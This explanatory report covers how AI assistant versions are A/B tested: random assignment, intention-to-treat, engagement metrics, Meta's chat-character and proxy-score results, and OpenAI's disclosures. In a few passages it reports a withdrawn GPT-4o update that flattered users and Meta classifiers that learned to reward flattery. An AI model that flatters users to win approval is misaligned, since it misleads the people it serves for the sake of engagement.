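# A/B tests of AI assistant versions and the later outcomes of their users

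## What a randomized test of assistant versions is

An A/B test randomly assigns a product's users to two or more versions and then compares the groups. Search engine companies and retailers use such tests for decisions as small as the layout of an advertisement. Developers of AI assistants, the chat and coding products built on large language models, use them to decide whether a new version should replace the current one. A version here means whatever determines the assistant's answers: the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the system prompt (standing instructions the developer puts before every conversation) and the settings the assistant runs on.

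Developers mostly score these tests by what people do inside the product, such as whether they press a thumbs-up button or come back the next day. Developers could in principle use the same random assignment to find out whether users of one version later learned more, made better decisions or felt better than users of the other. People disagree about whether developers could measure these outcomes and whether they should, and much of the disagreement depends on how an ordinary test works.

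### From a candidate to a release

Each group in a test, together with the version it receives, is called an arm. The control arm keeps the existing version and the treatment arm gets the candidate, in the usual terms set out in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023).

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes in unusual detail how Microsoft engineers chose which models to A/B test. Copilot is a coding assistant that suggests edits while a programmer types, and the engineers wanted one model to do the work of three. Before any outside user saw a candidate, they saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps and tested each copy on 19 cases hand-picked from failures that colleagues had noticed earlier. They then ran promising copies on four larger offline benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that need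 no live users. The team used the best of those copies in its own work and put them through larger human evaluation studies. Only the few copies that passed these stages reached an A/B test.

For the test, the engineers drew a small random fraction of eligible users and split them equally between the arms. On RedNote, a Chinese social platform with an AI search feature, the developers used a common method that they describe in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026). A hash function turns each user ID into a number that looks random, and the remainder after dividing that number determines the user's group. The same ID always gives the same number, so users get the same version each time they return, and the developers can link a week of behavior to that version.

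A test with more users can detect smaller differences, but it exposes more people to a version that may turn out badly. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend splitting all users evenly, which detects the smallest differences, but only after a trial at lower percentages to catch gross errors. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) typically gave each arm 10% of traffic when testing Meta's AI chat characters.

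The system then logs behavior for a fixed window. Most of the Copilot experiments ran for at least seven days, the shortest for five and some for 14; Meta's chat characters got one week. Weekday users differ from weekend users, so a window of whole weeks is safer. At the end the analysts average each measure within each arm and report the lift, the percentage difference between the two averages:

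lift = 100 × (test average ÷ control average − 1)

If people in the test arm used the assistant on 3.3 days of the week and people in the control arm on 3.0, the lift is 10%. Analysts report the lift with a confidence interval, which shows how much of the gap chance could have produced. They also check the testing system itself by looking at whether each arm received its intended share of users and by running A/A tests, in which both groups get the identical product. At the usual 95% confidence level, an A/A test should show a statistically significant difference only about one time in 20.

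After the test, developers use the launch metric to decide whether to release the candidate version. In practice, they often use a target plus several guardrails, which are measures that must not get worse. The Copilot engineers accept a candidate only if it achieves its intended improvement with no statistically significant loss on a guardrail. They still hold back a release when the intervals are too wide to rule out harm, or when colleagues testing it find a flaw they consider unacceptable. If no candidate qualifies, they go back to the data, the training or the client software and try again.

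Many changes never reach a randomized test, because tests use up time and users. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) wrote that results at Meta take seven days and that a typical experiment settles only a handful of the comparisons teams want. They therefore built an offline score that predicts which candidates will raise engagement (how often and how much people use the assistant) and used it to choose what to test. On 113 comparisons from experiments run after they froze the formula, the score never predicted a clear gain where the experiment found a clear loss, or the reverse. Agreement was only moderate when the two versions were in the same capability tier, which is the harder case. Launch decisions still depend on the randomized result. Some business platforms cannot run the test at all. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*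 (2026) reports that they often have no practical way to keep a control group on an old model, so everyone switches at once and analysts have to rely on observational data.

### Why the assignment has to be random

Kohavi and Longbotham give an example from Office 365, Microsoft's office software. Users who saw more error messages and suffered more crashes were less likely to cancel. Heavy users see more errors because they use the product more, and they also cancel less, so the correlation doesn't show that errors reduce cancellations.

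If volunteers who are offered a new assistant return more often, the new version may not be the reason, because people who try new models are probably the people who would have returned anyway. Random assignment removes this bias because nothing about a person influences which arm of the test they are in. With enough users, the arms will be nearly alike in age, enthusiasm, occupation and everything else, including traits nobody recorded. Outside events also affect both arms. As *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) points out, a holiday or a competitor's launch moves both averages together. Any remaining difference between the arms comes from the version or from chance, and the confidence interval accounts for chance.

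The conclusion covers only the effect of giving this version, as a whole, to these users over this period. If the candidate has both a new model and a new system prompt, the test cannot separate their effects, which is why the Copilot engineers hold everything constant except the change under test.

### Comparing people by the arm they were assigned to

Randomization makes the groups comparable at the time of assignment, but analysts can undo this by later dropping people or moving them between groups. Ferreira and Tanni (2026), in *Why intention-to-treat matters*, describe a Brazilian trial of two kinds of breathing support in which 117 of 1,766 patients switched from their assigned treatment to another. Many switched because they were getting sicker. Excluding everyone who switched would have left healthier patients in each group and might have made each treatment look better than it was.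 Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened next.

In a test of assistant versions, leaving is the equivalent of switching. In an invented example, each arm has 1,000 users, of whom 500 are enthusiasts who use the assistant six days a week and 500 are casual users who use it two. The control arm averages four days. In the test arm, the candidate annoys 300 of the casual users into quitting before the week of counting begins, and changes nothing else. An analyst who counted only the people still active in that arm would find an average of 4.9 days, a lift of 21%, and call the candidate a success. Among everyone assigned to the arm, with the leavers counted as zero, the average is 3.4 days, a loss of 15%.

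Nie and colleagues report two measures for every test. For engagement breadth, they score each person in the analyzed group one or zero for each period of the window, depending on whether she engaged, and average all the scores. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among only the people who had any. Depth can therefore be distorted as in the invented case, so a reader should not take a rise in depth as good news without also checking breadth.

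When software assigns accounts to versions by ID ahead of time, many of those accounts never show up during the test. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) warns that these absences are far from random, since infrequent users are the most likely to be missing. Leaving out accounts that did not open the assistant during the test still keeps the arms comparable, as long as the rule is the same for both, because a version cannot have driven away someone who never used it. Leaving out accounts that opened it once and never again does not keep the arms comparable, because the version may have driven those users away.

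The second condition of intention-to-treat is that the analysis must include everyone who was randomized. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of a guideline for reporting medical trials, states both conditions. An analysis of usage easily meets the second, because a person who doesn't use the assistant can be counted as zero usage. This is harder with ratings, because a person who doesn't rate an answer leaves no rating to average, and the version may affect who gives ratings.

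Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated a test in which users in the two arms were equally satisfied. In the simulation, 15% of one arm and 9% of the other answered a survey, and the chance of answering depended on satisfaction. Comparing the answers directly showed a false gap of seven percentage points, because the respondents were not a random sample even though users had been randomly assigned to the arms.

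### Four things a test can record

Suppose a user has a week to decide on a job offer. She pastes it into the assistant and asks whether to accept. What a developer learns from her depends on the kind of measure it uses.

A **rating of a single answer** is a user's reaction to one reply, such as a thumbs-up. Users give it within minutes, before they have decided anything. Few people leave one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply, and that people often used it to end a conversation warmly.

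For a **choice between two answers**, the product shows her two replies side by side, perhaps one that urges her to accept and one that asks about the pension, and she picks the one she prefers. This records only how she ranks the two replies, and both could be poor. Because she has read both, researchers cannot attribute her eventual decision to either version, so this measure, unlike the others, cannot be extended to later outcomes.

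**Usage over days** comes from the logs. If she returns on Thursday for help with a counter-offer, the developer records another active day, just as it would if she returned because Monday's advice had confused her. One such measure is retention, the share of users still using the assistant after a stated time. That time varies a good deal. Han and colleagues counted people who were active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day. *SkillChain* (2026), on a shopping assistant, reports one return rate for the same week and another for a full seven days.

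A **later outcome** is what happens in a user's life after the conversation, such as whether she took the job, is still in it a year later, or would make the same choice again. The developer has to ask her or get a record from somewhere else, even if she has deleted the app. An outcome experiment is a randomized test whose main measure is a later outcome.

The line between usage and later outcomes is not always clear. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a test of a property-search assistant, run from April 7 to May 8, 2026, that counted both clicks and scheduled visits to homes. Scheduled visits rose by 4.8%. A scheduled visit is closer than a click to what the user wants, but the user books it through the assistant, so it is recorded in the same log. It doesn't show whether the user bought a home or liked living there.

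### Choosing a version and training a version

Ratings, choices and return visits are called user signals, the data people generate while using a product. Developers use these signals for selection and for training, which are easy to confuse. In selection, the developer uses them to decide which finished version to release, without changing any weights. In training, the developer uses them to adjust the model's weights, so that it becomes more likely to produce whatever received a good signal.

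Han and colleagues used one classifier for both selection and training. They trained it on past conversations to estimate how likely a reply was to receive a Love reaction. For selection, they used it to score ten successive models on the same 10,000 prompts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that A/B tests had found. They proposed using it, along with other checks, to block releases that would do worse. The classifier also supplied part of the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that samples replies, scores them and shifts the model towards those with high scores. They trained three models with different weights on the Love score and then tested them with users in a three-arm test.

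Choosing between models on a measure pushes them towards it less strongly than training on it does. A three-arm test allows one choice among three models, while the training behind those models took on the order of 10,000 steps, each of which could move the model towards higher reward. The effects of selection can still add up over repeated tests. Meta's chat characters went through eight public versions in under a year, each tested on engagement. Selecting training examples is also a form of training, so the term "selection" can mislead when applied to work like that of Nie and colleagues, who chose examples using predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuation of the chat.

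### OpenAI's review sequence in May 2025

In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company laid out how it reviewed updates to ChatGPT, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had come through the process and flattered its users. The post is dated May 2, 2025 and describes practice at that date. It gives four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful a model would be to its users.
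- In spot checks, experienced staff spent time talking to each candidate. They called these "vibe checks" and meant them to catch what the numbers might miss.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch. They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and also with answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress.
- Small A/B tests came once a candidate looked like an improvement and had been through the safety checks. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns.

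That last item includes three of the four kinds of measure, but not later outcomes. OpenAI did not say how many users were in these tests, how long the tests ran or what result a candidate needed to pass. OpenAI also used thumbs data as an additional reward signal in training the April update, so the same kind of data helped to train the model and then to evaluate it.

In the same post, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative grounds even when A/B results looked good. It also planned, in some cases, an "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before a release. These users may well notice something that averages hide, but because they would be volunteers, comparing them with everyone else would have the same problem as the Office 365 example.

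## What the published tests score

OpenAI named the user data it looked at before a release but published no results from its tests. The most complete published results come from companies that make chat characters for entertainment, and long conversations are arguably the purpose of those products. Makers of coding tools have also published a few tests, which come closer to measuring whether the work got done.

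### Conversation length at Chai

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to invented characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues used mean conversation length as a proxy for engagement. They trained a reward model, which scores replies, on labels collected automatically from users' behavior. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the system threw out the low-scoring ones.

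Irvine and colleagues tested this on groups of 10,000 new daily users. The strongest variant lengthened conversations by 70% and raised retention by more than 30% over the plain chatbot, which ran on a small open model, GPT-J 6B. That is decent evidence that conversation length can stand in for retention on an app of this kind. But both measure usage, and a user can have a longer conversation without being any better off. They also wanted to use the latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn. Meta later described a similar retraining loop for a much larger product.

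### Meta's chat characters

Nie and colleagues worked on a product that lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. They built 15 versions from Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, seven before the public rollout on July 29, 2024, and eight after it. Their stated goal was to improve engagement breadth and depth, and they contrast this with ordinary assistants, which users expect to be knowledgeable and truthful.

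For a group of n people, the two measures are:

breadth = (1/n) × sum over people of (periods in which the person engaged ÷ periods in the window)

depth = total engagement of the group ÷ number of people with any engagement

In an invented example, the control arm has five people who, over seven days, are active on 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 days and send 60, 30, 20, 10 and 0 messages. Breadth is 14/35, or 0.40, and depth is 120/4, or 30 messages. The test arm is identical except that the fifth person tries the product once and sends five messages. Breadth rises 7.1%, to 15/35, but depth falls 16.7%, to 125/5, or 25 messages, although nobody used the product less. Depth can therefore fall because a version attracts light users, or rise because it drives them away.

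The table shows each public version's percentage lift over the model then in production, with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns show how often Meta's reward model rated the new version's reply above the old one's, on conversations from real users and on those from staff and contractors.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
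| 8 | −0.4 (±1.3) | +3.5 (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7 (±1.0) | +1.4 (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1 (±1.2) | +3.8 (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5 (±1.0) | +18.2 (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05 (±0.4) | −2.9 (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1 (±0.6) | +19.4 (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8 (±2.4) | +11.2 (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4 (±0.5) | +5.0 (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

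In Nie and colleagues' figures, six of the eight versions had a positive lift in both breadth and depth. Version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Nie and colleagues write that seven versions improved on both, but that count is correct only for each measure taken separately. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically clear gains on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth for version 14 and 19.4% in depth for version 13, which are large for a one-week test.

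Some of the gain came from new picture features rather than conversation, and such a feature can account for most of a model version's lift. Version 9 was the first to offer pictures on request. In a separate seven-day test, that feature raised breadth by 1.7% over text alone, about as much as version 9's whole lift. Version 10 could also send a picture without being asked, when the model determined that one would enrich the chat. Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of engagement in that version.

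Multiplying the eight breadth lifts together gives a combined lift of about 21%. That would be the accumulated effect only if every gain lasted beyond its week of testing, and Meta reports no test of version 15 against version 7. Total engagement rose over the nine months, but Nie and colleagues caution that model updates do not account for all of the growth. Keeping a group of users on an old version for a long time, known as a holdout, would have measured the accumulated effect directly.

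Meta also checked for side effects, with mixed results. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But version 7 scored 50.5% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size, and it lost nearly 20 points on one of the two coding benchmarks. Those losses may be acceptable for a chat character. More importantly for this report, Nie and colleagues describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but did not measure whether users' well-being changed.

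### Version 12 and the reward model

Developers cannot train a model directly on breadth or depth, because both are measured only for groups of people after a week of use. Meta instead had annotators pick the more engaging reply from each pair, and trained a reward model to predict their choices. It then used reinforcement learning to move the chat model towards replies that the reward model scored highly.

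The reward model preferred version 12's replies on user traffic 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any public version, but real users' depth fell by 2.9% and breadth did not change. On internal traffic, the reward model preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. A reward model is reliable for replies similar to those it learned from, but the chat model's training had pushed it towards unusual replies whose high scores were unreliable.

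They responded that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and that a wide gap between user and internal traffic should count as a warning. The 65% limit fits their own results poorly, because two of the most successful releases exceeded it, version 11 with 66.5% and version 14 with 68.1%. The gap between user and internal traffic separates version 12 from the others much better. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and less for the rest, although eight versions are few to base a rule on.

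Meta could see the mistake because the A/B test measured engagement directly instead of relying on the reward model's estimate. But nothing in the published evaluation was designed to show whether a version that raised engagement also left its users lonelier or worse informed.

### From user reactions to training data

User behavior was also used to train later versions. Nie and colleagues trained small classifiers on logged conversations, each to predict one kind of user reaction to a reply. They tried five reactions and kept two. p(continue) estimates the probability that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes of the reply, and p(thumb up) estimates the probability that the user gives the reply a thumbs-up.

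The two scores help choose training examples through rejection sampling. The developers take a prompt from recent user traffic, have one of their models write several replies, and score each one. They keep the best reply as a training example if its score passes a threshold and discard the rest. The preference model, the reward model trained on annotators' choices, supplies the main score, and the two user-signal classifiers add to the ranking. For every new version, the developers rebuild the collection with the latest traffic and train the next chat model to imitate the replies in it.

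In this loop, developers train classifiers to recognize replies after which users continue the conversation or press thumbs-up, then train the next version on replies that the classifiers score highly. An A/B test measures whether people use the product more with that version. Several of these steps can reinforce an assistant's habit that keeps people talking, even if no one asked for it.

Nie and colleagues decided that using the classifiers as a direct reward in reinforcement learning was too risky. Users seldom give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but often give one to the final answer, so the thumbs classifier scored long answers above questions. People also tend to give a thumbs-up as they say goodbye, when the model is thanking them or wishing them a good night, and the classifier learned to score flattery highly. The mix of positive and negative reactions differs between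 kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a classifier can predict reactions well from the topic alone, regardless of the quality of the reply. The classifiers also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Rejection sampling weakens these biases because it can only choose among replies that a model has already produced, while reinforcement learning can keep moving the model towards whatever scores highest. Rejection sampling doesn't remove the biases, because a classifier that scores flattery highly will still favor the most flattering of several draft farewells.

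Meta used engagement in A/B tests to choose training methods as well as which models to release. Using prompts from the latest model's traffic instead of prompts from older versions raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. One reinforcement learning algorithm beat another by 1.5% in breadth.

### Return within six hours and engagement over seven days

Meta's second published program concerns a multi-turn assistant that can use tools. In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported on 489 comparisons of a candidate with its control, from 27 randomized experiments. The experiments measured the change in engagement over seven days, and Li and colleagues built their offline score to predict that change.

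Their prediction uses past conversations, each labeled positive if the user began a new session within six hours of the end of the last one. A classifier learns to predict this label from a conversation and the assistant's reply. Each candidate then answers a fixed set of 4,832 cases, and the classifier scores its replies. The raw score is the difference between the candidate's average and the control's.

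The raw score is on a different scale from a seven-day experiment, and it may be wrong in systematic ways. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a calibration on earlier experiments:

predicted effect = d × (b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + b₃z₃ + b₄z₄)

Each z is a fact the developers know about the contrast before the experiment starts, each b is a weight, which Meta keeps secret, and d adjusts for how long the experiment runs. Two of the four facts are the raw score and whether the candidate's capability tier is higher than, lower than or equal to the control's. The team then froze the formula and applied it to new experiments.

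The first batch after the freeze had 90 contrasts, 22 of them between models of different tiers. The experiments found a statistically clear effect in all 22. In each one, the raw score predicted that the candidate would raise engagement, with an interval that excluded zero, but the candidate lowered it.

The classifier had done better on cross-tier contrasts in earlier experiments, where 57 of its 64 decisive calls were right. Its errors were concentrated among the contrasts with the highest positive scores. It made seven decisive calls on the top eight, of which six pointed the wrong way and none was right. All 22 later candidates scored between 0.43 and 0.71, a range where the classifier was already failing, while nine in ten of the earlier cross-tier contrasts had scored below about 0.16.

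This explains the failure statistically but leaves open what users disliked. Li and colleagues don't say whether the losing candidates came from the higher or the lower tier. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the six-hour label counts a quick return the same whether the user has a new question or the last answer failed. A version that leaves work unfinished could therefore produce quick returns and still lose people over the week. The classifier may also have misjudged an unfamiliar style of reply.

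The calibrated score got all 22 directions right, entirely because of the tier term. The formula repeated the 22 errors without that term, and still got all 22 right when the term was kept and the classifier removed. The correction came from what Meta had learned in earlier tests about differences between tiers, which outweighed the classifier's output, and not from any improvement in the classifier's ability to recognize replies that would keep users.

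The next batch, with 113 contrasts from eight experiments, showed the same pattern. Across tiers, 31 calls based on the raw score were in the wrong direction and one was correct, while all 33 calls based on the calibrated score were correct. Within a tier, calibration raised F1, which combines the share of calls that were right with the share of real effects found, only from 63.0% to 66.7%, and the true gain could be zero. This limits the correction's practical value, because Meta mostly uses the tool to compare training checkpoints and system prompts, and these comparisons usually fall within one tier.

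Five other offline evaluators in use at Meta, including model-based judges and rule-based checkers, did worse still. On a shared set of 157 contrasts, the best of them reached an F1 of 46.7%, against 72.4% for the calibrated score. Two of the five used win rates, and their low scores, though approximate, suggest that the version whose replies win comparisons is often not the version that raises weekly engagement.

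Li and colleagues checked whether the length of the experiment mattered by comparing results at three days and seven days. Every effect that was clear at both points kept the same direction. This may reasonably reassure a product team that needs an early answer, but the check covers only four more days of the same outcome. They also state that "the optimization target is not user welfare" and that the score should never serve as a launch criterion. The experiments that launches depend on also measure engagement.

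### Measures closer to task success

Microsoft has talked about a "successful session rate" for Copilot, its general assistant (not GitHub Copilot). Judging by its name, this is a better measure than session length, because a session that solves a problem in one minute should count as a success and an hour of failed attempts should not.

The success rate depends on who decides whether a session succeeded, and Microsoft does not appear to have published its rule. Users could rate their own sessions, but few do. A second model could read the transcript, but it would have to infer success from the user's words, and someone who writes "great, thanks" after receiving a wrong dosage or a nonexistent court case would look satisfied. The success rate also rises if a version drives away people with difficult problems, because the remaining sessions are easier, just as losing light users raises depth.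 Counting successful sessions per assigned user would avoid this, but it would again reward frequent use.

*Improving agent with semantic search* (2025) describes an A/B test by Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Both arms used the same model, but in one the agent could search the user's project by meaning, while in the other it had only ordinary text search. Semantic search raised code retention, measured as the share of the agent's code that stayed in the project, by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% on projects with at least 1,000 files. Without semantic search, users sent 2.2% more follow-up requests that expressed dissatisfaction.

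Cursor pointed out that many requests need no search, which lowers the average effect. The larger gain on big projects fits that explanation, since the right file is harder to find there.

Code retention is a stricter measure than initial acceptance, because a programmer may accept a suggestion just to test it and delete it ten minutes later, while keeping bad code can cause her problems. It also reflects some of what happens to the work after the conversation. But code with a hidden security flaw can stay in a project for years, and a programmer may delete a prototype within days even if it was useful. Although retention is close to a later outcome, it doesn't measure whether the software worked or whether the programmer could maintain it.

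Later outcomes are easier to measure in coding than in most other uses of an assistant, because the product can track the work after the answer. An editor can record whether a suggested function is still in the code. When a chat assistant advises someone to change medication or confront her sister, it normally has no information about what happened next unless she comes back and tells it.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose

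The companies behind the best-known assistants have published less about their tests than Meta has about its chat characters. OpenAI disclosed more than most in May 2025, but it did not explain how it weighs one measure against another. It has since stated aims for ChatGPT, including that people find it useful enough to return to, but these aims are not a rule for choosing between versions.

Google publishes benchmark results and safety evaluations in its Gemini model cards and reports how many people use the Gemini app. Its launch announcements have cited scores from LMArena, a public site where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. Those comparisons take place outside Google's products, so the scores are weak evidence of what happens when Google assigns Gemini users to different versions.

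Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models cover capabilities, safety tests and the models' behavior. The company has written that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and not through compulsion. That statement describes how the model should behave but doesn't cover what Anthropic would do if a less compulsive version lost users in a test.

Google and Anthropic do not appear to have published the launch metrics for their assistants, the effect size that would decide a release, or a set of results like Meta's. They may choose versions by engagement or by task success, or rely more on offline evaluations, but readers cannot check. Meta's practice with entertainment characters may not be typical of the industry.

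In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, whose software assigns users to versions of a product and analyzes the results, in an all-stock deal worth $1.1 billion. OpenAI was already a customer, and Statsig's founder and chief executive, Vijaye Raji, became chief technology officer of OpenAI's applications business. Software of this kind can compare any outcome that its operator feeds into it, including a test score or survey answer collected three months later. The purchase shows that OpenAI takes experiments seriously, but it does not reveal which outcomes the company compares.

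### OpenAI's figures on teenagers

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. They use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to The Indian Express (*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*). In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user paused or ended the chat within five minutes.

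Infocom, a Greek technology site, gave further figures from the report. More than 80% of the teenagers with sessions over three hours had made at least one request related to learning. In one week, almost 1.2 million teenagers used a tool that illustrates ideas in mathematics and science, and more than 180,000 used Study Mode, which guides students through a problem step by step.

The figures in this coverage all measure time, breaks, topics or the use of features, not later outcomes. A teenager's request for help with homework counts as a learning request whether the teenager learns the method or copies the answer. Readers can also infer little about the rest of a three-hour session from one such request.

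Short average use is reassuring evidence that typical teenagers don't spend their evenings with a chatbot, but it is less informative about the people at most risk. Two percent of the 1.2 million teenagers who used one study tool in one week is 24,000, and the total number of teenage users must be larger than 1.2 million.

The break figure is harder to interpret because the coverage gives no comparison group. Many chats end within any given five minutes, even without a reminder. A figure near 50% would mean the reminders had little effect if 45% of chats would have ended anyway, but a large effect if only 10% would have. OpenAI could measure the effect by randomly withholding the reminder in some conversations.

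A similar problem affects OpenAI's claim that users with access to its teen version sent more messages about education. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 18, 2026) says the company automatically places people in this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, so assignment is not random. Part of the increase could come from the start of the school year if OpenAI compared the same teenagers before and after the launch, or from age differences if it compared them with other users.

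On the day of the report, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published its own tests of the teen version, which used more than a dozen test accounts. It found that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. Neither the tests nor OpenAI's reply shows how real teenagers fared.

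OpenAI also announced three years of support for the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital and its student council. According to Infocom, the stated purpose is to gather young people's suggestions on digital well-being, parental controls and safety alerts.

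## The case for judging versions by approval and return

Most published tests count what people do inside the product. Developers can argue that this is sound as well as convenient, because users know what they wanted from the assistant, so a version they like and come back to has probably given it to them.

### Users as judges of their own purposes

People use an assistant for many purposes, such as settling an argument about football or drafting a complaint to a landlord. Defenders of approval and return argue that users know their own purposes far better than the developer does, so the developer should go by what they choose. Economists use the term revealed preference for what people's choices show about what they want.

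A nursing student might ask for a summary of a novel she has to read for a compulsory literature course. An experiment that scored versions on how much users learn would favor one that made her work through the book. But she may want the evening for pharmacology, which she will need on the ward. She is better placed to weigh the two subjects than the developer, who has only her request to go on.

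People also use a tool less after it fails them, so their behavior can reveal a problem without a survey. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* covers three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, with 10 million people in all. Those who saw intrusive ads later produced up to 6% less traffic, searches and clicks, and the reduction continued over sixty days. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave one group of users a very bad experience. Three months later, the group had not fully recovered to its earlier level.

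A developer that doesn't judge versions by its users' approval and return needs another standard, which will largely be its own idea of a good life. Its staff would have to decide how much time with a chatbot is too much, or whether adults should learn to write their own letters, for people in dozens of countries who disagree about such things. Professionals are also poor at predicting which changes will work. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, according to Kohavi and colleagues, and a change in clicks is presumably easier to predict than what will make a stranger's life go better.

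This is a strong argument for letting each person choose her own assistant, but a weaker one for choosing a single version for everyone based on an average. If 55% of users prefer the new version and 45% the old one, releasing the new one to everyone overrides the verdict of the 45%. The developer also chooses how to measure users' verdicts, and the measures can conflict, since a version can gain thumbs-ups while losing return visits.

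### Speed, cost and coverage

Return visits are a more practical measure than later outcomes. Developers already log visits, so counting them takes almost no extra work, and a test can produce a result in a week. If developers surveyed users a year later, they would probably have replaced the tested model several times by then.

Developers can also measure return visits for nearly all users, including those who would ignore a survey, without asking about their health, marriages or exam results.

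The claim that these measures cover almost every user applies only to return. Approval covers far fewer users because so few people rate answers.

### OpenAI's August 2025 statement

OpenAI made its own version of this case to users on August 4, 2025, three months after its post on sycophancy. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) distinguishes time spent from return visits, which are usually both called "engagement." The company writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product often means the product worked. But it does look at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

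OpenAI also argues that its interests match its users', because people whom ChatGPT helps will want to keep subscribing. This argument has some merit, since longer use by a subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs the company more without bringing in more revenue. The argument is weaker for a product funded by advertising, because every extra minute is another chance to show an ad.

A user's return is still only indirect evidence that they did what they came to do. In the same post, OpenAI mentions the withdrawn GPT-4o update and says it is improving how it measures long-term, real-world usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment.

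Parts of the post also fit badly with a pure revealed-preference view. If a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help her think the question through rather than give the answer she asked for. The company's overall test is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support, which is an onlooker's judgment. OpenAI could reply that leaving the decision to her respects her autonomy better than deciding for her. That seems reasonable, but it is a view about how people ought to make decisions, which OpenAI could not have got from counting return visits.

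Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, has continued to talk about users returning. In a podcast interview with Lenny Rachitsky, *Nick Turley* (2025), he praised one of ChatGPT's capabilities as "incredibly retentive," meaning that it keeps people coming back. The published description of his March 2026 interview with BG2Pod, *ChatGPT*, lists retention as a topic, along with why long-term engagement matters more than raw growth.

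According to a third-party summary of the BG2Pod interview, ChatGPT's retention curves "smile." A retention curve tracks people who started at the same time and plots the share still active. It normally falls and then flattens, but ChatGPT's later rises because many people who left return months later when they discover new uses. If that is right, a user's absence in the second week is weaker evidence against a version than proponents of this measure assume. The user may have had no complaint about the answers and nothing more to ask.

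### Sessions per user at Bing

The distinction between long use and repeated use comes from web search. Kohavi and colleagues report that a bug in a Bing experiment caused the search engine to show very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked more ads, which were now better relative to the results. Bing's executives had set query share and revenue per search as two of their main long-term goals, so a test that used queries and revenue per user as the matching short-term measures would have favored the broken version.

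The team's solution was to split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users cannot be used to compare arms, because the experimenters decide how many go into each. Queries per session is ambiguous, because it may rise when people are struggling or fall when they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which the team made a key part of Bing's launch metric, reasoning that satisfied users come more often.

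In an invented example, each user in the control arm has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. A fault in the new version raises queries per session to 2.3 but makes some people return less often, so sessions fall to 9.6 per user. Total queries per user rise by about 10%, to 22, but sessions fall by 4%. A team would release the faulty version if it judged by total queries, but not if it judged by sessions per user.

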